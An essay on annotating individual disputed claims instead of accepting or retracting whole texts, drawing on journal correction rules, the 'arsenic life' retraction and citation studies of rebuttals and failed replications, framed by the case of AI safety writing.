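# Annotating disputed claims in influential AI safety writing instead of accepting or rejecting it

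## Annotation as a third option beside accepting and rejecting

An annotation is a dated note attached to a text to record how readers should now take one or more of its claims. The text itself stays available. Journal editors annotate papers that contain errors, legal publishers annotate court decisions that later courts have weakened, and some authors annotate their own old essays. Annotation is relevant to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because many of the field's central arguments come from a fairly small number of essays, books and papers. Critics dispute parts of those works, and in a few cases the authors have taken claims back.

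Suppose an often-cited essay reaches its conclusion from four premises, and one turns out to be false. Readers who accept the whole essay accept the false premise too and may build on it. Readers who reject the essay lose three premises that nobody has faulted. They may also assume the conclusion is false, which a bad argument for it doesn't show. A note on the false premise could prevent both mistakes, but readers may never see it, it may itself be wrong, or they may treat any note as a reason to dismiss the essay.

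### The notices that journals issue

Scientific journals have detailed rules for marking flawed texts, and many editors take theirs from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) or the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). COPE advises editors and publishers across disciplines, and ICMJE writes recommendations for medical journals. ICMJE (2026) announced the current recommendations in January.

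The mildest formal notice is the erratum, or correction, which fixes a specific error in a work that otherwise stands. Cambridge University Press's *Corrections, retractions and removals* uses "erratum" for mistakes by the journal or publisher and "corrigendum" for mistakes by the author, but the journal issues both notices, so "erratum" covers both here. Under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal should also post a new version of the article with the changes and their dates, archive the earlier versions, and add a note to each that a newer one exists.

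ICMJE limits corrections to errors of fact that somebody should have recognised at the time of publication. It directs disagreements, and claims that later science has overtaken, to letters, online forums and new papers, but that route is not always available. In *Post-publication reviewing* (2026), Annie Whamond recalls going through the policies of psychology journals for a student research project and finding that most did not support self-correction of this kind and few were open about whether they accept critiques.

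Journals use the term "editor's note" loosely. COPE's *Expressions of Concern*, from a 2018 discussion, includes "editorial note" among the possible names for an expression of concern, which is a more serious notice. Under the *Corrections & Retractions* policy of a journal at UIN Sunan Kalijaga, an Indonesian university, an editor's note is the only kind of notice that gets no index entry and no links to and from the article. The editors write it, and they typically assert only that a concern exists. *Concerns for whites, retractions for the rest?*, a polemical post on the blog For Better Science, reproduces several such notices, including one from *Clinical Cancer Research* in December 2024. The journal's editors alerted readers only that two images of protein tests, in different figures, appeared to be the same.

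Editors issue an expression of concern to warn readers that a paper may be unreliable when they have not established that it is. On 4 September 2025, COPE published separate guidance on these notices together with version 3 of its retraction guidelines, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* (2025). Editors should now issue one when concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but they know too little to choose between correcting and retracting, or when resolving a credible concern will take several months. COPE allows for three outcomes: the editors find that the paper needs no change, they correct or retract it, or they fail to settle the matter. In the third case, the notice can stay up permanently, which leaves readers with a reason to doubt the paper but no prospect of learning how much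 they should doubt it.

A journal can publish an expression of concern without the authors' agreement. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the editor may be its sole author. In July 2024 the editors of *Oncogene* published an expression of concern about a paper (reproduced by For Better Science), although one of the paper's authors did not agree to it. The editors listed four sets of suspiciously similar images, figure by figure, reported the authors' position that the conclusions were unaffected, and advised readers to interpret the figures with caution.

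Even a retraction, the most severe notice, is a form of annotation. It means readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings, but ICMJE wants the paper to stay in public view with a label on the abstract, the full text and the PDF. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Honest error is sufficient grounds, and *Science* has widened its own criteria in the same direction. ICMJE prefers that the paper's authors sign the retraction but accepts the editor's signature alone. COPE gives the editor the final decision unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Publishers may help with the investigation and sign jointly.

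Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society turned COPE's advice into an unofficial decision chart, published in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. In the chart, a correction is for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions, a retraction is for clear evidence of unreliable findings or misconduct, and an expression of concern is for serious doubts that the evidence doesn't settle. None of these fits well when a paper has several findings and one is clearly wrong because of an honest mistake. ICMJE partly addresses this with retraction and republication, in which the journal replaces the paper with a corrected version after further review. But this still applies to the whole paper, and it takes a lot of work from everyone involved to fix one sentence.

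### Two errata lists

Authors who keep their own errata can make more specific corrections, though not all of them do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, humanity will go extinct. The *Errata* page on the book's website has three entries, all for the first printing. Two correct dates. The book had put the appearance of an AI persona called @truth_terminal a year too early, and had dated the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, to 2018 instead of 2017. The third entry is more substantive and concerns computing power. The book described new algorithms that let developers match the previous year's best model, "often" with 10 per cent or even 1 per cent of the computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares change "often" to "sometimes" and say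 the recent figure tends to be 33 per cent.

That last entry weakens a supporting claim about the speed of progress but doesn't change the thesis. Nothing on the page addresses the thesis itself, which is consistent with ICMJE's distinction between errors and disagreements, since the authors have conceded no mistake there. The shortness of the list is some evidence about the accuracy of the book's dates and figures, but not about extinction.

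The second list concerns an article that Alexander Coppock and colleagues published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2023. They ran eight survey experiments during the 2020 US election to measure how far fact-checks moved people's beliefs, and questioned the same people again a week later and, on some issues, more than two weeks later. Coppock's website now has *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, with eighteen entries. Most are minor, including eight that fix the reference list, where one cited author has the wrong initial and another work has its authors in the wrong order. One entry changes the total sample from 17,681 people to 17,629.

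Entry 4 is a withdrawal. The article had reported that 66 per cent of a fact-check's initial effect remained after one week and 50 per cent after more than two. The recalculated figures are 48.9 and 34.3 per cent. The one-week effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, but the later one is not, with an interval from minus 7 to 76 per cent of the initial effect. Because of a copy-and-paste error in the analysis code, one model used people's answers from the second survey instead of the third. That model produced the only table cell that supported the two-week claim, so that claim is withdrawn and the one-week finding stands. Some evidence of a lasting effect remains, because the correction kept nearly its full effect on one of the six issues that the team followed for more than two weeks. No effect was detectable on the other five by then.

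In entry 16, a faulty filter in the code had included respondents who never saw the claim in question, which diluted the estimated effect of fact-checks on how warmly people rated the politicians and institutions involved. Fixing the filter raised the estimate from about 0.2 points to 0.80. The article's qualitative claim that facts move beliefs much more than attitudes still holds, but the ratio is roughly thirteen to one, down from the fifty-five to one that the published figures implied. A separate audit in June 2026 found the same attitude effects to three decimal places.

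Entries 4 and 16 are claim-level notes. Each concerns one identified claim and leaves the other claims as they were. A whole-text notice is a warning about an entire work that doesn't identify which claims fail. If the journal's editors had put a general expression of concern on this article, a reader who wanted the one-week result would have had to doubt it for no good reason, and a reader about to cite the two-week result would have had no more reason to doubt it than anything else in the paper. A verdict on a whole paper also can't convey that a finding was right in direction but wrong in size. Whole-text notices are appropriate when the fault affects everything, as when the data are fabricated. In other cases, they save the editor work but leave readers to find out which claims fail.

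Annotating individual claims takes more work than accepting or rejecting a whole paper. The Coppock errata are based on a full reproduction of the published analysis from archived data and code, and some errors surfaced only when somebody rebuilt the tables cell by cell.

### Four questions for judging an annotation

A reader of the original may not see the note. ICMJE's rules on labels and two-way links are meant to prevent this, but errata on a separate website have no such safeguard. The owner of a first printing of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot tell from page 213 that "often" has been changed to "sometimes". Someone who reads the Coppock article on the publisher's site will learn of the eighteen entries only if that site links to them.

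Notes also differ in how precisely they identify the claim. The *Oncogene* editors identified the images precisely but didn't say which conclusions rest on them, so a non-specialist would struggle to use the notice. The most useful notes identify the failed claim, why it failed, what else depends on it and what survives.

It also matters who wrote the note and who can veto it. Authors know their own arguments best and have the most to lose by admitting a fault. Randy Schekman, a cell biologist, chaired a US National Academies committee on corrections and retractions. He hopes its November 2026 report will lower the "huge psychological barrier" that authors face in correcting honest mistakes, as 文 (2026) puts it in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news report. The committee proposes, in National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, treating correction as a normal part of science and keeping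 the editor's judgement about a paper's reliability separate from any inquiry into misconduct. Letting an editor act without the author's consent removes the veto, but the editor may understand the argument less well. With a critic's note, the worry is instead that it concedes too little to the original.

The last question is who keeps the note current. Delay is the more familiar problem. Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to data from the Retraction Watch database. Nobody can tell how much of that is editorial slowness, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem. The National Academies want editors to assess a concern within 4 weeks and resolve most cases within 25 weeks. COPE sets no timetable because cases vary too much in length, its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch.

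Annotations also need maintenance, as much as the texts they annotate do. New entries in the Coppock errata go at the end, so that anyone who has cited an entry by number can still find it. But entry 4 relies on entry 18, which suggests that somebody rewrote entry 4 after the later discovery, and the entries have no dates to confirm this. Entry 16 still includes a sentence describing it as the only entry to change a reported effect, although entry 4 changes two, a small lapse in a careful list.

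### Why AI safety is a hard case

Much of the founding writing of AI safety appeared in blog posts, books and preprints (papers posted without journal review). No journal editor oversees this writing, so nobody can attach an expression of concern over the author's objection. On a personal blog, the author alone decides whether to add a note, what it concedes and how long it stays up. A critic can only publish elsewhere and hope that readers find both pieces. The author can also change the text without notice, and then people who quoted the old wording appear to have misquoted it.

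The journals' rules would help only partly. The disputed claims in AI safety are largely forecasts, analogies and conceptual arguments, which ICMJE would class as matters of debate rather than errors. ICMJE also allows editors to leave papers more than about ten years old uncorrected, partly because the authors or data may no longer be available, and several of the field's most cited texts are older than that. Because an essay has no code to rerun, working out what depends on a doubtful premise takes judgement, and two competent readers may reach different answers.

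Informal venues can still set their own rules. The website Peaceful Science set up a committee in 2020 under Stephen Matheson, chief editor of the journal *Cell Reports*, and adopted the committee's report as its *Correction Policy* (2021), with a public history of revisions. The policy covers the site's articles and blog posts but not its discussion forum. That distinction would be hard to apply in AI safety, because a good part of the field's early literature consists of forum posts on LessWrong.

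## The arsenic life paper: printed with criticism in 2011, retracted in 2025

*Science* printed criticism of a disputed paper in 2011 and retracted the paper in 2025, so readers can compare the two treatments of the same text. Felisa Wolfe-Simon, then a NASA astrobiology fellow, and eleven co-authors published the paper online on 2 December 2010 as *A Bacterium That Can Grow by Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus*. Phosphorus is one of six elements that make up most of the molecules in living things, and as phosphate it links the units of a DNA strand. Arsenic is in the same group of the periodic table and forms a similar compound, arsenate, which is toxic partly because it replaces phosphate in a cell's reactions and the products soon fall apart. A bacterium that could build its molecules with arsenate would have widened the range of places where life might exist, and NASA announced the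 result at a press conference about the search for extraterrestrial life.

### The claim and the objections

The team isolated the bacterium, GFAJ-1, from the sediment of Mono Lake, a salty, alkaline and arsenic-rich lake in California. They grew it through repeated transfers in a medium with plenty of arsenate and no added phosphate. *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) describes the two observations behind the claim. In the low-phosphate medium, the cells grew only when arsenate was present. Gel slices holding the cells' DNA also contained arsenic, and Wolfe-Simon's team estimated from this that arsenic had replaced about 4 per cent of the DNA's phosphorus.

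Critics first objected that the medium contained phosphate. The authors had measured 3 to 4 micromolar as an impurity, which earlier work on microbes suggested was enough for moderate growth. The authors argued that the impurity alone could not explain the growth, because control cells in the same medium without arsenate did not grow. That argument holds only if the arsenate contained nothing else that helped the cells grow. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, recalls in *Why one biologist says it's not too late to retract* (2021) that he was among several scientists who suspected the arsenate was contaminated with phosphate.

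The other main objection was that DNA links made with arsenate would fall apart in water within a second, according to chemists whose work Khedkar summarises in *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*. *A Molecular Dynamics Study of the Structural and Dynamical Properties* (2013) gives the links in normal DNA a half-life of roughly 30 million years in water at 25 °C. Wolfe-Simon's team replied that proteins or compartments inside the cell might shield the arsenate links from water.

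*Effect of arsenate substitution on phosphate repository of cell* (Singh and Giri, 2018) calculates a rate that implies a half-life of six or seven days, much longer than the one-second figure. Its computer model includes the stacking of neighbouring bases, which slows the reaction. The decay is still about twenty trillion times faster than the paper calculates for normal DNA, and much too fast for genetic material.

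Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, had a more practical worry, that the arsenic might not have been part of the DNA. In December 2010 the authors issued a first reply to their critics, and Redfield (2010) set her concerns beneath their answers in *Preliminary Response to Questions Concerning the Science Article*. The team had precipitated the DNA only once, not washed the pellets and skipped a final clean-up step, so loose arsenate from the medium could have contaminated the DNA.

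### What the journal added in 2011 and 2012

*Science* printed the paper on 3 June 2011, six months after publishing it online, along with eight technical comments by critics, a response from the authors and a note by the editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts. In the note, quoted in Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on 'arsenic life'* (2025), Alberts mentioned "specific concerns about the research article's methods and interpretations" and said that the collection would help readers assess both the claim and the criticism. He didn't say who was right, but he added that the authors were making the strain available to other laboratories, which later mattered more than anything in the exchange.

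Cooper (2025) reports in *Scientists behind controversial 2010 arsenic-based life study clap back* that the authors, in their response, still called their interpretation "viable". Sanders accuses them of making the data look weaker where it suited them. The original paper gave the phosphate in one medium as 3.7 micromolar, plus or minus 0.4, but the response gave the margin as 0.8. He also says they ignored a second batch of medium whose figures contradicted their premise. This is one hostile critic's account, but it identifies a real weakness of printing a debate. An author's reply can introduce new errors, and there may be no further round to correct them.

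In July 2012 *Science* published two attempts to replicate the work. Reaves and colleagues, including Redfield, obtained GFAJ-1 from the original team. It would not grow in the published medium, even with ample phosphate, until they added small amounts of nutrients such as the amino acid glutamate. With these added, it grew without arsenate at every level of phosphate they tried. They suggest that the original arsenate may have contained an impurity that had the same effect as their glutamate, but they say they don't know what caused the discrepancy.

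Their work on the DNA was more decisive. They purified it from cells grown with a little phosphate and a lot of arsenate, and at first found arsenate at levels similar to those in the original paper. Three washes with distilled water removed most of it. The remaining arsenate was less than 0.1 per cent of the phosphorus, compared with the claimed 4 per cent, and none was detectably bonded into the DNA. The DNA also stayed intact during two months in a refrigerator, when arsenate links should have caused it to break into pieces.

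So the original experiment probably had two separate contaminations. Traces of phosphate in the medium fed the bacteria, and arsenate from the medium stuck to the DNA. The second replication, from ETH Zurich, supports the phosphate explanation. *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports the replication's main result, that the strain grew with 1.7 micromolar phosphate but not with less than 0.3, however much arsenate was available.

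The authors later complained that neither study faithfully reproduced their conditions. The complaint has some merit for the growth experiments at Redfield's laboratory, where added glutamate let the cells divide every 90 to 180 minutes instead of about every 12 hours. It seems weaker as a defense of the DNA claim, because the critics found the same arsenic signal as the original team and then removed it with water.

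*Science* released a statement with the two papers saying the new research "clearly shows" that GFAJ-1 cannot substitute arsenic for phosphorus to survive, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*. Yet the journal did not retract the original paper. A spokesperson for its publisher said a correction should ideally come from the authors, who needed time to study the new results. Wolfe-Simon still thought very small amounts of arsenate might enter the cells' molecules and be hard to find, and the authors never issued a correction.

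### The changed criterion

Holden Thorp, by then editor-in-chief, retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. In his notice, quoted at length in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper*, he explains that in 2012 the journal used retractions only for editors to warn of data manipulation or for authors to report problems that had emerged after publication. The editors still see no misconduct, but the standards "have expanded", and a retraction is now appropriate if the editors determine that a paper's "reported experiments do not support its key ...", even without fraud.

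No new evidence about the bacterium had emerged. The retraction notice mentions continuing media inquiries, and the retraction process began after a *New York Times* reporter contacted the journal for a profile of Wolfe-Simon, who had left research after intense online abuse.

Ten of the eleven living authors signed a letter of protest. They conceded that they could have written and discussed the work more carefully, but stood by the data and described the dispute as a normal scientific disagreement over interpretation. They also argued that *Science* had gone beyond COPE's guidelines, because the notice alleged no misconduct or error.

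The authors are mostly wrong about COPE, whose guidelines had long allowed retraction for honest error. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Chemistry World that the decision was consistent with guidance issued well over a decade earlier. *Science* had changed its own practice. Both sides accept that a major error can justify a retraction, but they disagree about whether the paper contained one.

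Ariel Anbar, a geochemist at Arizona State University and a co-author, says the team obtained its data "honestly and correctly" and that the data allow several interpretations. He is partly right, since the instruments did detect arsenic and nobody has accused the team of inventing a reading. But the paper presented those readings as measurements of DNA, which was false if the sample also contained loose arsenate. Failing to clean a sample properly is an error of method, and it is hard to call that a difference of opinion. Alberts, who had overseen the 2011 exchange, supported the retraction and asked why the team had not run the obvious experiments in the years since.

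Anbar's complaint about procedure is stronger. The retraction notice does not mention contamination, and neither did any of the drafts the authors had negotiated over. Thorp and Valda Vinson, the executive editor, gave that reason in a separate blog post, which the authors first saw when a reporter sent it to them. Thorp answered that the journal would not usually put such detail in a notice, and that the point had been around since 2011. Even so, the retraction notice was the journal's most severe and visible note on the paper, and it was less informative than the comments printed fourteen years before.

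A wider worry is that the criterion would justify too many retractions. Anbar said it would mean retracting half the literature, since scientists are always revising their interpretations. Sanders replies that the paper's evidence never supported its conclusions, so this was not a sound paper overturned by later research. He is right to distinguish a paper that was unsupported when it appeared from one that science has since overtaken, but editors may find the distinction hard to apply. In this case, they relied on replications from 2012 to judge a paper from 2010.

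NASA, which had funded the work, objected that *Science* had "singled out" this paper (statement reproduced in Cowing, 2025, *Science Magazine Retracts NASA Astrobiology Paper*). The journal's record doesn't entirely support this. By Thorp's count, 11 of its 20 retractions since 2019 were for honest error, two of them against the wishes of some authors. (A spokesperson's count, reported in Scientific American's *'Arsenic Life' Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, was ten.) But *Science* has no plans to review other papers that it printed with technical comments. Thorp says it needs a detailed technical challenge and evidence it can judge without help from the authors or their institution. This is a sensible use of editors' time, but it means that a flawed paper will remain unretracted if nobody challenges it.

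### What a newcomer could learn before and after

Nicholas Williams, a chemist at the University of Sheffield, called the retraction "a needless step" because nobody in science was being misled. Terence Kee, at Leeds, would have preferred to leave the paper in the record with links to the responses. Redfield agreed that nearly everyone knew the work was mistaken but wanted to protect newcomers to the literature. These positions depend partly on whether people from outside the argument found the criticism.

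The June 2011 print issue contained both the paper and the criticism of it, but the criticism was harder to find online. Science News noted that in 2012, readers of the paper's web page had to scroll past 11 links to suggested reading before reaching the studies that contradicted it. The top of that page would have been a good place to tell newcomers, as the journal bluntly did elsewhere, that GFAJ-1 cannot use arsenic in the way the paper claimed.

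Some later authors do seem to have missed the point of the criticism. *From Phosphorous to Arsenic*, a review published in May 2012, almost a year after the printed comments, repeats the original team's reasoning that the control experiment showed the leftover phosphate was negligible. The 2013 study of arsenic in cell membranes states that GFAJ-1 had incorporated arsenic into its DNA, then adds that the work received "many controversial comments". In November 2018, Singh and Giri wrote that the "discovery" of arsenic-based DNA in GFAJ-1 had surprised the scientific world. They do not discuss the failed replications from six years earlier, although their own calculation suggests that such DNA could not last. Wu and colleagues, however, cited both the claim and its refutation that same year, and correctly described the strain as highly resistant to arsenic but dependent on phosphorus.

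Wu's group works on the bacterium itself, whereas the three papers that made the mistake are a broad review and two computational studies. These few cases among 326 citations, a count that includes the comments and the authors' response, cannot show how common the mistake was, but they do show that Williams was too confident. The 2013 paper also gives some support to Sanders's argument in Times Higher Education's *The 'arsenic life' paper's retraction is good* that printing comments alongside a response can make a bad paper look like one side of a legitimate dispute.

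The retraction added a verdict and put it where readers were more likely to see it. Patricia Foster, a research ethicist at Indiana University, supported the retraction so that anyone who opened the paper would see a caution. The warning can also appear in citations, and Khedkar's list of sources already puts "RETRACTED" before the title. It will not reach everyone, because many authors still cite retracted papers as if they were valid.

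Martyn Poliakoff, a chemist at the University of Nottingham, asked whether *Science* should have retracted the paper or left it up with a "health warning", according to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026). These options differ mainly in what the label implies, because a retracted paper normally stays readable. César Menor Salván, an astrobiologist at the University of Alcalá, has used the paper in class as an example of bad science, yet he told Science Media Centre Spain's *'Science' retracts controversial article on bacteria that used arsenic to grow* that retraction was excessive because it damaged the authors' reputations, perhaps unfairly. A prominent note in 2012 could have given the verdict thirteen years earlier with less harm to their reputations.

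### What survived

The claims that arsenic replaced phosphorus in the DNA and that arsenate sustained growth have both failed, but GFAJ-1 is still among the most arsenic-resistant microbes known. It thrives in 200 millimolar arsenate, five times the concentration in the original growth experiments. Wu and colleagues traced the resistance to two groups of genes. One lets the cell attach arsenate to a small molecule and pump the product out. The other protects the cell without the usual step of first converting arsenate into another form of arsenic, though how it works is less clear. Deleting both groups severely impaired growth in arsenate.

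The critics deserve most of the credit for showing that the bacterium is also very good at scavenging phosphate. Wolfe-Simon's team saw it grow in a medium with only a trace of phosphate and drew the opposite conclusion. All that still stands from the paper is the isolation of the strain, its tolerance of arsenate and the record of how much phosphate was in the medium.

An editor could put all this in a retraction notice, since the format allows a list of the findings that stand. Thorp wrote that the editors saw no misconduct, but he did not separate the scientific claims that stand from those that don't, and the word "RETRACTED" in front of the title applies to the whole paper. A microbiologist who now wants to credit the team that first isolated GFAJ-1 has to cite a retracted paper and explain why.

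## Whether later authors notice criticism and warnings

Some later authors repeated the arsenic life claim without mentioning that it had been challenged. Researchers have tried to measure how often criticism goes unnoticed by counting citations to larger sets of criticised papers or by reading the sentences that cite them. These two methods sometimes give different results.

### Seven fisheries papers and their rebuttals

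Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington published an early study, *Do rebuttals affect future science?*, in 2011. They chose seven prominent fisheries papers from *Nature* or *Science* that other scientists had rebutted in print. They then scored later articles by how far each accepted the original paper, with five for full support, three for neutrality and the lowest score for siding with the rebuttal. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, they also had to add an unexpected category for articles that cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked. About 8 per cent of the articles citing a rebuttal did this.

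F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323, a ratio of about nine to one. The better-known figure is that the originals averaged 17 times more citations per year. It is presumably higher because it compares single articles, and there were more than three rebuttals for every original. Citations to the originals did not decline after the rebuttals appeared, and only 5 per cent of those citations were critical.

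Authors who cited a rebuttal were on average neutral about the original paper, while authors who did not cite one accepted it uncritically. Some of this difference probably existed before they read any rebuttal, because people who already doubt a paper are more likely to look for rebuttals. The sample is also small and from one field, and Hilborn was not impartial, having written three rebuttals of a fisheries paper himself.

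A 2006 paper in *Science* by Boris Worm and colleagues presented evidence that losing marine species reduces what people get from the oceans. It also projected that all fisheries would collapse by 2048, which the press release highlighted. At least ten rebuttals followed. In *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, Branch (2013) examined 664 papers that cite it and found that only 11 per cent mention the 2048 projection. Because most cited the paper for something else, we could learn almost nothing from a steady citation count about whether scientists still believed the projection.

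In 2009 Worm and many of the critics wrote in a joint paper that they expected fish stocks to recover in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. Newspapers were slower to drop the prediction of collapse. In 2010 one still ran a headline about fish stocks being "eaten to extinction by 2050".

### Citation counts after letters, comments and failed replications

For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 critical letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* journals. A critical letter is a short paper published to criticise an earlier one, like the eight technical comments that *Science* printed with the arsenic paper. They matched criticised papers with uncriticised ones from the same journal and field, of similar age and with nearly the same number of citations when the letter appeared,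 and compared how fast citations grew over the next three years.

They found no significant difference in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or *Physical Review Letters*. In the other *Physical Review* journals, the criticised papers did slightly better, but the effect was small enough to be noise. Some letters in the sample aren't criticisms, which would dilute any effect. When the team checked recent letters by hand, only 65 per cent of those in *PNAS* were criticisms.

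Economists have a similar format. The *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, publishes comments that challenge its earlier papers, usually by reanalysing the data. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined all 56 comments from 2010 to 2020. After a comment appeared, the original paper averaged 74 citations a year and the comment averaged seven. In 46 of the 56 cases, the original had more citations per year after the comment than before.

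Ankel-Peters and colleagues conclude that the economics literature does not correct itself, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. They looked for a sharp drop in citations, mostly by inspecting graphs. When they ran a statistical test on 40 of the papers, citation growth had slowed significantly for 23, although citations were falling significantly for only five. They call this at most a weak signal of correction, and citations also tend to level off as a paper ages. Some comments confirm the original paper or fault only one of its results, so most citations of those papers ought to continue. But the pattern was the same when they kept only the comments that they thought later authors should cite always or sometimes.

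Researchers have studied whether psychology papers are cited less after somebody repeats the experiment and doesn't get the original result. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 that other teams tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by an estimated 5 to 9 per cent relative to successful ones, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original also cited the replication. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, Schafmeister (2021) analysed 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations changed.

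Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers after they failed to replicate with the numbers predicted from each paper's earlier trend. Citations were on average 14 per cent lower than predicted, at about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap widened with time.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A measured drop of 5 to 9 per cent that might be due to chance is compatible with a real drop of 14 per cent. Clark and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 100 failed replications to detect an effect of this size reliably, and von Hippel had fewer, because his 98 articles include some that replicated successfully. The 2015 project also reported its replications together, and Clark and colleagues suggest that large projects attract attention but make individual failures less prominent.

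The comparison groups differ too. Psychologists became more suspicious of small studies during the 2010s, and if that reduced citations to old experiments, Clark's method would attribute the decline to the failed replication. Von Hippel's method mostly avoids this problem, because the papers that replicated successfully were from the same year and were affected by the same suspicion. So 14 per cent may overstate the effect of the failure itself. But Clark's effect grew every year, and the three years that Chen and colleagues allowed may be too short to see much.

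### Unseen, or seen and rejected

If a paper's citation count doesn't change after criticism, perhaps nobody saw the criticism, or people saw it and were not persuaded. A note that readers missed should be closer to the text, but moving it won't help if they saw it and disagreed, and in that case the note may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues think most authors never see the letters. In the general science journals, only about 10 per cent of later papers that cite a criticised paper also cite the letter. The figure is about 15 per cent in the *Physical Review* journals, and both figures decline over time. Letters also get far fewer mentions in tweets and news stories than the papers they criticise. Authors who cite the letter tend to work on topics closer to the original paper, as one would expect if criticism reaches specialists but not outsiders.

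The argument relies on authors usually citing letters they know about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this, and the economics data count against it. The *American Economic Review* sends each comment to the criticised paper's author for review, so that author knows about it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 190 later papers in which original authors cited their own criticised work, and only 22 of these (12 per cent) also cited the comment. The rate among other authors in Chen's data is about the same. Original authors have an obvious motive for silence that others lack, but a missing citation is still poor evidence that an author didn't know about the criticism.

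Some comments may go uncited because researchers honestly disagree about what needs citing. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked original authors and critics whether anyone who cites the original paper should also cite the comment on it. Critics were much more likely to say yes.

Reading the citing sentences helps, because authors who reject a criticism sometimes explain why. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied four psychological effects that large replications by many laboratories had failed to reproduce. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the originals. The effects included ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, and facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression affects how they feel.

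Hardwicke and colleagues classified 604 articles by whether they cited the original study to support the effect, to oppose it, or to do neither, and a second coder checked each classification. For the 1988 study of facial feedback, favourable citations fell from 88 to 78 per cent after the replication, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7 per cent. For the main ego depletion study, from 1998, favourable citations barely changed, from 79 to 77 per cent. Most articles citing either study did not mention its replication. Between 2017 and 2019, the share that mentioned it rose from 13 to 41 per cent for facial feedback but stayed at around 20 per cent for ego depletion.

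Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both the original study and its replication and still favoured the original, so their authors had come across the warning. Of these articles, 31 defended the original and 29 gave no counterargument to the replication.

Of the 45 articles that defended an original study, including some that did not cite it favourably, only three had one of its authors on the team, so the defences did not come only from researchers protecting their own work. Most of the arguments were that the replication differed from the original in some important way. That is easy to say about any failed replication, but it has some basis here because the ego depletion replication used a computer-based task instead of the 1998 procedure.

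The computer-based task was adapted from a less famous 2014 study. More than 88 per cent of the later articles citing that study also cited the replication. The sample is small, since the 2014 study had only 36 citations in total, and the readers were probably specialists. Still, the result suggests that criticism can reach nearly everyone when the audience is small and the criticism closely matches the study.

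Citing sentences are imperfect evidence of what an author believes. An author can copy a favourable citation from another paper's reference list without having read the study, and one who has stopped believing a result may just stop citing it. Asking people directly avoids these problems. Hardwicke and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which psychologists who were shown replication results did change their stated beliefs, though modestly. The participants knew that researchers were watching them, which might have made them more willing to update.

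Even so, I would give the studies that read sentences more weight than the counts.

 They can separate support from opposition and the disputed claim from the rest of the paper, which a total cannot do.

### After an expression of concern or a retraction

Unlike letters and comments, which critics write, an expression of concern comes from the journal itself. By August 2016, journals had issued at least 230 of these notices, covering 300 publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Half of the initial notices dated from 2014 or later. They often came late, a median of 900 days after the article.

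The reasons and outcomes are clearest for the notices issued between August 2014 and August 2016, which affected 99 publications. About two-thirds raised concerns about the validity of the data, methods or interpretation, and only 11 per cent mentioned allegations or findings of misconduct. By December 2016, journals had retracted 29 of the publications and corrected five. For 28 others, the notice appeared to be the editors' final action, in some cases because the original data no longer existed. Another 30 cases were still open.

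A reader who saw one of these notices therefore learned that the paper had perhaps a three in ten chance of being retracted within a couple of years, and often learned nothing else. Some readers were unlikely to see the notice at all. Journals gave the notices inconsistent titles, put some behind paywalls and failed to submit others to PubMed. Nine had disappeared from the journals' websites.

Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does, if a failed replication reduces them at all. *Self-correction in science* (2022) reports that retraction cuts citations to less than half in the following years, leaving an average of about two a year. Part of the difference may be that only a retraction puts a label on the paper itself. But retracted papers also tend to have worse faults, so the comparison can't show how much the label contributes. If a retracted paper includes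 a sound finding, as the arsenic paper did, some of the lost citations may have been worth keeping.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

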